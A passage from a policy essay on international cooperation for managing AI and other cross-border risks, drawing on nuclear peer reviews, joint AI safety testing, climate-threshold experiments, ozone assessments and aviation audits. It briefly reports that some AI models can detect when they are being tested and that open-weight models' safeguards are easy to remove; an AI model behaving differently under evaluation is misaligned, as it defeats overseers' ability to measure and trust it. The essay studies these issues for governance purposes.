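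WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of experienced staff from other operators, often with several from abroad, spends two or three weeks at a plant. They watch people at work in the control room and workshops, interview them, and compare what they see with written standards. They then tell the managers what the plant does well and what it should improve, and WANO later checks on progress. Much of what the visitors bring is practical know-how of the kind Ding describes, such as how a good shift supervisor hands over to the next one.

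WANO keeps the reports confidential. If the findings were published, plant managers would have a reason to hide problems from the visitors, and governments might be less willing to admit foreigners. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants fixed the faults.

The evidence that peer reviews helped is encouraging but weak. The worldwide rate of unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly plants run, fell by more than half during the 1990s. But better equipment, stricter regulators and the money operators lose when a reactor stops could also have contributed. Researchers have no comparison group, since almost every operator joined.

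The 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is evidence against relying too heavily on peer review. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was a WANO member, but the plant's sea wall was far too low for the tsunami that struck. Peer reviews then focused on how people ran a plant rather than whether its design could survive such an event. WANO later made its reviews more frequent and added emergency preparation to them. The reviews have probably reduced everyday mistakes, but there is much less reason to think they protected plants against rare disasters nobody had planned for.

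WANO also has less power over its members than the American institute does. The American nuclear industry's insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so operators of badly run plants pay more. This penalty may matter more than the quality of the advice, since treaties outside trade and finance seem to work better when breaches have consequences. WANO relies mainly on peer pressure among executives, which is harder to apply between rival countries.

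### Which AI safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of AI safety research rivals such as the United States and China could do together. They judged the research by four ways it could hurt a participant. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

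The first two risks are serious because AI safety and capability are often hard to separate. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the systems both safer and more useful. Testers found that models often did better on hard tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers then built this instruction into their products. A state that shares its best methods for testing what dangerous systems can do may therefore also show its rival how to get better performance from such systems.

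The table condenses what Bucknall and colleagues conclude about four areas of work.

| | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps a rival catch up? | Exposes other secrets? | Lets a rival do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Mostly not | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Yes, by hiding flaws that fake compliance |
| **Protocols and good practice** | Unlikely | Unlikely | Avoidable by choice of topic | Not directly, but it could bend standards its way |
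| **Shared infrastructure** | Possibly | Possibly, but others would probably notice | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| **Evaluations of AI systems** | Only indirectly | Yes, for some methods | Yes, for cyber and weapons tests | Depends on the access it needs |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification here means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols include a common definition of an AI incident, rules for reporting one, and safety frameworks in which developers say what they will do if a system becomes too dangerous.

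The case for protocols is convincing, but the case for verification is weaker because of the two problems listed in the table. Developing a check that works on a rival's chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and a rival that helps build the check could leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point out that rivals are more likely to trust a tool they built together. That benefit may justify the risk.

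Their assessment covers the risks of cooperation but not how much each kind of research would reduce danger. Protocols carry little risk largely because they codify what both sides already know, so sharing them also adds little new knowledge. A test that reveals whether a system can help someone make a pathogen would add much more, but it is one of the hardest things for rivals to exchange. Their ranking is therefore a sensible guide to where cooperation can begin, but it doesn't show where cooperation would do the most good.

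### An area of mutual interest

Many researchers and companies in rival countries say they want to cooperate. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) says research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. The document came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from their Chinese rivals Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. Two researchers from a Chinese government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also took part.

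Their priorities include harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, ways to stop people retraining a public model to do harm, and evaluations that still work when a system can detect that it is being tested. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a particularly clear shared concern. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once a developer in any country releases one, nobody can recall it, and its safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

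The Singapore Consensus goes too far when it says that sharing much of this research has little or no competitive cost. It cites Bucknall and colleagues on mutual interest, but they consider tests of cyberattack capability sensitive and some testing methods useful to a rival. The contributors also agreed on what to study, which is easier than agreeing to share results. A Huawei researcher and an OpenAI researcher may both want better tests even if neither company is willing to show the other how its system failed them.

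Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On sexual images of children, they find the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and durable safeguards. If they are right, sharing knowledge will do little in such areas unless something also pushes companies to use it.

### What the joint tests have found

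The most practical cooperation so far is among governments that are mostly friendly. In 2024 several of them formed a network of national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems. The network includes Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

The network has run three joint tests, starting with a pilot in November 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The network published the results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to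 the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

*International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the third test, which had two parts. In the first, led by Singapore, two AI models acted as agents in about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools. The tasks, run in nine languages, tested whether the agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two other models judged how safely the agents behaved, and people who knew each language reviewed the judgements.

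The agents behaved safely in only about 40 percent of cases in English. One agent's best result in any language was about 57 percent, and the other's was about 35 percent. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation, the highest scores were around 99 percent. The gap is worrying, but it does not measure exactly how much harder it is to make agents safe, because the tests used different models and topics. English safeguards were slightly stronger overall, though not in every category.

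The judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and in most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. A judge that disagreed 23 percent of the time, always on the lenient side, would raise a true score of 40 percent to 63 percent. An institute that relied on such a judge could easily pass a system that should fail. This makes the finding useful to anyone who tests AI.

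In the second part, institutes from Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two models on two public sets of cybersecurity problems. They began with the same settings, allowing ten attempts per problem and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt, and then varied them. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Making the models' answers more random lowered one model's scores but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the test software appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have underestimated the models' abilities.

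These results mostly concern how to test systems rather than how dangerous particular ones are, as the institutes intended. The institutes used public problem sets and withheld the models' names, so little sensitive information was at stake. UK AISI acknowledges that the cybersecurity part covered few models and had limited statistical power. The exercise shows that institutes in different countries can divide up technical work and learn from it, but not that any developer made a system safer as a result. Since the participants were not rivals, it also provides little evidence about whether rivals could do the same.

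The network moved further from the word "safety" after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* says the change also affected its mandate. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and find out what a model can really do. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

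The narrower focus may help the network survive, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still want accurate measurements. But it may also leave nobody responsible for saying what should happen when a measurement is alarming.

### Could sharing make a race more dangerous?

Critics of cooperation worry that sharing safety knowledge will also spread knowledge of how to build more capable AI. American and Chinese scientists already publish together often, and since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers than any other country. Such contact does spread capability. In 2015, for example, researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory invented deep residual networks, a way of building AI systems with many more layers, which developers around the world then used.

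The risk is real, but it is a reason to share selectively, not to withhold everything. A state can share a principle without its own implementation, as the United States did with early warhead locks, or share a test's results without its questions. Withholding everything is also dangerous if the rival will deploy the technology anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a model to show that, when rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the danger to both can fall if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to take risks with a technology it barely understands. A government would rarely help a bitter enemy catch up because of a model, but the result gives reason to doubt that every leak makes the world less safe.

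States may also use a technology more once it is safer, which can raise the total risk. Suppose a new method cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 percent each time a state deploys a system, and the state then deploys three systems instead of one. The total chance of disaster rises from 10 percent to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. With two deployments it would have been slightly below 10 percent, so whether the method makes states safer depends on how many more systems they deploy.

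*Safety Not Guaranteed* models this response, which economists call risk compensation. Two states learn more about a technology over time, and one starts ahead. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a better chance of winning but carries more risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the degree of enmity between them.

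In the paper's main numerical example, each state has a 25 percent chance of advancing in each period, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The table shows how the overall chance of disaster changes if safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 percent. These chances are calculated from the model's rules, with both states following the least dangerous stable strategies.

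| Enmity | Overall risk before the improvement | Overall risk after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 4% | 16% |
| **0.6** | 27% | 16% |

When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version is very risky, neither state deploys anything at first. They use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up before the leader has fully mastered the technology. Once the risk falls to 15 percent, both rush to deploy the most powerful version they have, and the race becomes about four times as dangerous. When enmity is 0.6, both rush even at the higher risk, so the same improvement makes the race less dangerous.

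The second row is an important reply to the objection. Sharing safety knowledge is most likely to help when rivals are hostile and will deploy whatever happens, and most likely to backfire when they would otherwise have been patient. Unfortunately, hostile rivals are also the least willing to share. A government that does not know which situation it is in cannot tell from the model whether to help.

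Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that it may sometimes be better to wait to share a safety method until it greatly reduces the danger, or to make less powerful versions of a technology safer so that states prefer them. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. Armies have held back partly because a machine might kill civilians or start a war by mistake, and a modest safety improvement could remove their hesitation while leaving much of the danger. The three researchers don't conclude that scientists should keep safety research secret.

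This argument is serious for methods that make a dangerous system easier to use. It is much weaker for accident reports or tests that reveal hidden dangers, because learning that a system is riskier than it looked gives a state a reason to wait. More use can also be worth some extra risk if the technology is valuable. The model's only outcomes are winning, losing and disaster, so it leaves out benefits that a safer technology might bring, such as medical treatments or cheaper energy. The numbers come from a theoretical draft written in 2022, and nobody has measured how governments respond to safer AI.

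### What does an institution add to publication?

Scientists can publish most safety knowledge without a treaty or permission from an international body. Publication reaches everyone, including countries that no international group would admit. The United States shared its early locks without creating an organisation to do it. For a simple method with no secrets, an institution adds very little beyond helping people find it.

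An institution is more useful when results have to be comparable. The network's tests showed that settings such as randomness can change a score, so ten institutes publishing separately might report different scores without knowing why. Agreeing on common settings is a coordination problem, so the institutes have to meet and write the settings down, but no one has to enforce them.

Some safety knowledge also cannot be published safely because it would help attackers. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold data from cyber and weapons tests and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. A closed network could share such material with trusted members. Because China is not a member, the present network can do this only among countries that mostly trust each other already.

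WANO's peer reviews suggest that sharing knowledge can also get people to act on what they already know. Plant managers can ignore a published standard, but visitors can see that they are ignoring it and ask why. If existing methods could have prevented many AI incidents, such visits might do more good than another research paper. Such reviews would be harder to arrange in AI. A Finnish nuclear plant rarely competes for customers with a Korean one, but leading AI companies all sell to the same customers, and a visiting engineer could learn what a competitor most wants to know.

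Permanent staff who work for no company could carry out the reviews instead. The reviews would then lose some of the practical knowledge and peer pressure that make WANO's visits useful, and American and Chinese companies would still have to trust the staff to keep their secrets from both governments. A confidential exchange of accident reports would be an easier first step. Each company could remove details of its own system before telling the others what went wrong, and none would have to let competitors into its facilities.

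## Can a shared scientific assessment make states act?

Warhead locks and accident reports help a state make a technology less dangerous, but governments also need to know how large a danger is before deciding what to give up to avoid it. In the mid-1980s, atmospheric scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy, but those estimates were no help in running refrigerators without CFCs.

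A shared assessment, in which experts from many countries describe how large a risk is, might change what states do if it settles an honest disagreement. Suppose each of two governments would lose 100 in a disaster and give up 2 by exercising restraint. One government thinks restraint would cut the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, so it expects to gain 5 for the 2 it gives up and wants an agreement. The other thinks the cut would be 1 point and refuses. If a joint panel persuades both that the right figure is 3, both will want an agreement. If it persuades them that the figure is 1.5, neither will. So an assessment can also end a demand for action, which is good if the estimate is right.

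An assessment may also make denial riskier for governments. When a United Nations panel published its first report on AI in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know", as UN News (2026) reported. But denial is risky only if voters, courts, other governments or somebody else will penalize it. A government that faces no such pressure can ignore a report without consequence.

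An assessment may show where the threshold lies beyond which harm becomes sudden and severe. Laboratory experiments suggest that knowing the threshold can matter more than knowing exactly how bad the harm would be.

### Ten students and 150 poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend, so nobody could lose their own money.

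Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these figures, but nobody had to stick to them. The experimenters did not tell the students that the game was about climate change.

Ten groups played each of four versions. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, the students knew the range, and a computerised wheel picked the value after they had bought their chips.

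| Threshold | Loss per student | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| **150** | €10 to €20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| **100 to 200** | €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| **100 to 200** | €10 to €20 | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, and the other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, students pledged about 16 chips each and bought about 8. Sixteen of those 20 groups made disaster certain. The other four had at most a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and none avoided it.

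### Why the location mattered more than the size

The payoffs explain most of this. When the threshold was known to be 150, a student could expect to finish with these amounts, in euros.

| | Other nine buy 15 each | Other nine buy none |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys 15** | 32.50 | 10.75 |
| **Buys none** | 22.75 | 16.00 |

Fifteen chips cost €6. A student who buys none while the others do their part saves €6, but gives up €0.75 in group earnings and loses €15 in the disaster. Each student therefore does best by doing what the others do. The threshold turns a collaboration problem into a coordination problem, specifically the assurance game described earlier. Students who could talk to each other usually solved it without inspectors or fines. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies the same reasoning to large emitters such as China and the United States. If one of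 them is confident that enough others will cut emissions, it has a selfish reason to cut too, because its own effort decides the outcome.

When the threshold is uncertain, students are again tempted to free-ride. If it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the €0.05 in earnings, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group. The students therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because the group does best by buying all 200 chips, but each student would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

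Uncertainty about the loss changed little because cheating at a known threshold saved a student only €5.25 on balance. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was enough to deter it. An assessment may therefore not need a precise estimate of a disaster's harm, as long as it shows that the harm would clearly exceed what a state could gain by cheating.

### How precise would the scientists have to be?

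Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*. Buying an expensive chip is then worthwhile for the buyer when

15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that *R* can be at most about 15.8. The paper compares five ranges, with 100 students in each.

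| Possible threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range by ten chips made every group fail, as the theory predicted. The figures for the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the paper probably reuses the earlier groups, and only the three middle rows are new evidence.

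Real governments negotiate repeatedly and may learn more as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested these conditions with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group fell short of the threshold, players lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed to $84–156 or $108–132.

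With a threshold of $120, 90 percent of the groups that knew it would have escaped, compared with 30 percent of those that stayed uncertain throughout. The wider warning raised the latter share to 40 percent and the narrower one raised it to 70 percent. With only ten groups in each version, even the rise to 70 percent could be due to chance, though the narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the later rounds. Only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A late but precise warning seems to help without making success reliable.

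These experiments show what an assessment might do once everyone believes it. The students had no reason to doubt the range they were given, they all faced the same loss, and none gained from another's misfortune. Rival governments may dispute the range, and some may expect to suffer much less than others.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years using expert assessments. One panel studies the ozone layer, and another studies how ozone loss affects people and nature. A technology panel, which includes engineers from the industries concerned, reports on substitutes for the controlled chemicals in each use, such as refrigeration, foams and medical inhalers, and advises on which exemptions to allow. Governments receive the panels' findings without first negotiating the wording.

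Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its unpaid authors review published research in cycles of roughly five to seven years. Delegates from its 195 member governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This approval makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it takes days of negotiation and gives objectors a chance to soften the text. The reports inform talks in which each country now chooses its own target.

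States acted much faster on ozone than on climate change. A large international assessment of ozone appeared in 1986, and states signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In March 1988 another expert panel reported that CFCs were very probably the cause, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. Treaty members agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out. The IPCC published its first climate assessment that year, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 percent.

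The ozone panels do not explain the whole difference. A few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were feasible, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. The treaty's trade restrictions, which Barrett and Dannenberg stress, also put pressure on countries to join. Because replacing CFCs cost little and staying out of the treaty carried strong penalties, countries might have acted even if the panels had been mediocre.

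The technology panel probably did speed up the phase-out, however. In his history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson gives such assessments much of the credit for the rapid cuts after 1987. Once engineers from the affected industries had said that a substitute would work, a government could no longer claim that a faster phase-out was impossible. The IPCC also reviews ways of reducing emissions, but it has no comparable role in deciding which uses of coal or oil a treaty will still permit.

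Climate negotiators tried to supply a threshold in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which cited a scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, but countries then pledged too little to meet that goal. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the groups that faced an uncertain threshold. Scientists do not know that disaster begins at 2°C. One well-known estimate puts the collapse of the polar ice sheets anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a much wider range, relative to its midpoint, than the students could cope with. A goal that negotiators choose does not carry the automatic punishment that made the known threshold work.

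### Who assesses AI?

Two international bodies now assess AI's risks for governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and has agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host (UK government, 2025). The first full edition came out in January 2025, and two shorter updates followed that autumn. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China and the European Union. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

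The 2026 edition reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It found that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that testing had become harder because some models can detect when they are being tested.

The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They include two scientists each from the United States, China and Germany, as well as members from Russia, Iran and Israel. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

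The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), found that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel was less certain about other dangers, writing that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology but that researchers still poorly understand the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

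Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue is for exchanging views and cannot impose binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

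The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, but the American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. China voted in favour. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a China-based body with contributors from Alibaba and Tencent, also recommends a system centred on the UN. The report is not an official statement of Chinese government policy, but Beijing has gone further in one respect by proposing its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

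American opposition matters more than its one vote in a lopsided count, because the United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China has 15 percent. An assessment cannot settle a disagreement between the two leading countries if one of them rejects the body that produced the assessment. Individual American scientists still take part, so the findings may reach Washington through Congress, companies and universities even if the administration ignores them.

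### Are such panels too slow, political and cautious?

An IPCC-style cycle would be far too slow for AI. The UN panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. The panel took only about three months from its first meeting to its first report, and it plans short briefs on urgent topics between annual reports. Working this quickly, it produced a broad survey of existing research and had little time to settle contested questions. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says a fuller report will follow in 2027.

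Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may have lost the chance. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, and writing reports faster cannot solve it. The ozone treaty suggests a partial answer, since states signed it before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole and then tightened it as the evidence improved. That worked because the first controls were modest and the treaty had a built-in process for revising them.

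Government experts on AI also lack access to much of the evidence, because they mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Ozone researchers could fly instruments into the atmosphere and measure it themselves. Giving an international body the power to require test results from developers, even confidentially, would probably improve assessments more than a faster publication schedule would.

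Tony Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific assessment bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and decline if they lose the balance between the two. The UN panel has some protection from political pressure because its members have promised not to take instructions from governments, and its report reflects broad agreement among them without line-by-line approval by states.

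Politics did limit what the panel may study, though. The resolution that created it excludes military AI, so the panel cannot assess the weapons and military advantages that give rival governments their strongest reasons to race. Independence cannot make up for this serious gap. The International AI Safety Report does not fill it either, because it also concentrates on general-purpose systems outside military use.

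Ressa told reporters that the UN panel deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Requiring consensus can leave out the estimates that should worry governments most. Suppose nine experts think restraint would cut the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point and a tenth thinks it would cut it by 30. The consensus figure is 1 point, but the average is 3.9. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100 and restraint a loss of 2, the consensus figure favours doing nothing and the average favours restraint. The tenth expert may be wrong, so the average is not always the better guide. A panel should therefore publish the spread of opinion and the reasons for it, and the UN panel's mandate includes recording disagreements.

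Caution also has an advantage, because when scientists from rival countries accept an alarming finding, a government will find it harder to dismiss the finding as one side's propaganda.

### Does AI have a threshold to find?

Nobody has identified a level of capability at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and there may be no single level. Companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, but the United Nations panel points out that no common standard or outside check applies to these thresholds.

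The logic of the student experiments suggests why a vague danger would restrain developers so little. Suppose a developer gains 1 from each further step in capability, but one of the next 20 steps, nobody knows which, would cause a disaster and a loss of 50. The first step carries a 5 percent risk, or an expected loss of 2.5, so the developer stops. If the fatal step could be any of the next 100, the first carries only a 1 percent risk, or an expected loss of 0.5, so the developer continues. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, but the gain exceeds the expected loss for the first 50 steps, which together carry a 50 percent chance of disaster. A rival close behind would give the developer a reason to go further.

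The lack of a threshold therefore weakens one way an assessment could make states act, but not the others. To protect the ozone layer, states needed to agree that the harm was serious and that they could afford to avoid it, but they did not need to know of a precise threshold. Trade restrictions then gave them a reason to keep to the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing treaties this way when the natural threat is not a clear enough deterrent.

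A panel could also recommend a threshold for governments to adopt, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a system, or a test result that shows a model can evade its operators' control. Crossing the threshold would not automatically bring disaster, so a state could still gain by cheating, and the agreement would need inspection and penalties. Choosing the test before any system fails it would help, because governments that do not yet know whose system will fail first have less reason to argue for a standard that suits them.

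## How can an international body manage a risk that crosses borders?

A limit on dangerous systems does not protect anyone from a country that ignores it. Suppose ten countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of an accident that would spread beyond their borders. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The table shows what happens when some countries change their standards.

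| | Risk in each of nine states | Risk in the tenth | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten alike** | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| **Nine tighten, one loosens** | 0.1% | 5% | 5.9% |
| **Nine eliminate their risk** | 0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| **All ten tighten** | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If nine states cut their risk tenfold and the tenth becomes careless, the total risk is 5.9 percent, most of it from the tenth. Even if the nine made their own work perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 5 percent. They would reduce it far more by getting the tenth to match their level of safety.

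The nine other states' strict rules may be part of the reason the tenth became more dangerous. If safety rules raise costs in nine countries, companies have a reason to move risky work to the one without such rules. Once the tenth state's risk reached about 8.7 percent, it would cancel everything the others had achieved.

A state may be lax because it cannot afford to be careful, or because most of the harm would fall elsewhere. Suppose a safety programme costing 2 a year would cut one state's annual risk of an accident by 4 percentage points, and an accident would do damage worth 100, 20 of it at home. The programme is worth 4 a year to the world but only 0.8 to the state paying for it, so that state refuses. The other states would gain 3.2 a year. They could pay it between 1.2 and 3.2 a year to run the programme, which would leave everyone better off, or threaten it with a penalty worth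 more than 1.2 a year.

Besides writing a minimum standard, an international body can audit whether states meet it, help those that cannot, and organise consequences for those that refuse. Because some accidents will happen anyway, it can also pass on warnings and coordinate the response.

### Auditing the regulator

Minimum standards matter in aviation because countries rely on each other's safety checks. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept the pilot licences and aircraft certificates that another state issues, provided that state meets ICAO's minimum standards. One careless regulator can therefore let unsafe aircraft fly over other countries. ICAO at first relied on governments to report where they fell short, but many did not. The United States began checking foreign regulators itself in 1992, and ICAO made audits compulsory for its members in 1999.

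Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) examine a country's aviation regulator rather than its airlines. They check whether the law gives the regulator enough power, whether it employs enough trained inspectors, and whether it makes airlines fix the faults it finds. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but it publishes the audit results and warns other countries about serious weaknesses. Those countries can then refuse to let the audited country's airlines land.

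In 2015 auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting services there. Thailand set up a new regulator within the year and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The audit probably worked because other countries responded by restricting Thai airlines.

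It is harder to say how many lives such audits have saved. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torres estimated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. The risk was already halving about every ten years before compulsory audits began, presumably because aircraft, navigation and training improved. It fell faster after ICAO began publishing audit results, but the timing alone does not show that publication was the cause.

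Audits also give little protection when the fault lies with a leading country. The United States does well in ICAO's audits, and other countries largely accepted its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. AI governance could easily have the same problem, because most of the leading developers are in two countries and other countries may have little choice but to trust those two countries' regulators.

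### Paying for ozone-safe refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol needed poor countries to join as well as unwilling ones. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its controls, but China and India still stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in giving up the controlled chemicals. For example, if re-equipping a refrigerator factory costs $10 million and the new process saves $2 million, the fund can cover the other $8 million. A committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money.

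China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Funding and the treaty's limits on trade with non-members both gave them a reason to join, so their decisions don't show which mattered more. Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it would miss its deadline for phasing out CFCs. Members restricted where it could export the chemicals while donors paid to close its factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

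Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere is falling. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Estimates of what would have happened without the treaty rely on models. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues calculated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. They assumed that emissions would have kept growing by 3 percent a year, which multiplies them tenfold in 78 years. This is too pessimistic as a prediction, because governments would surely have acted as skin cancers multiplied. A 2015 study led by Martyn Chipperfield covered a shorter period and found that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013. Even if Downs and colleagues are right that the first cuts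 were shallow, the treaty required much deeper cuts once members tightened it and paid poorer countries to take part.

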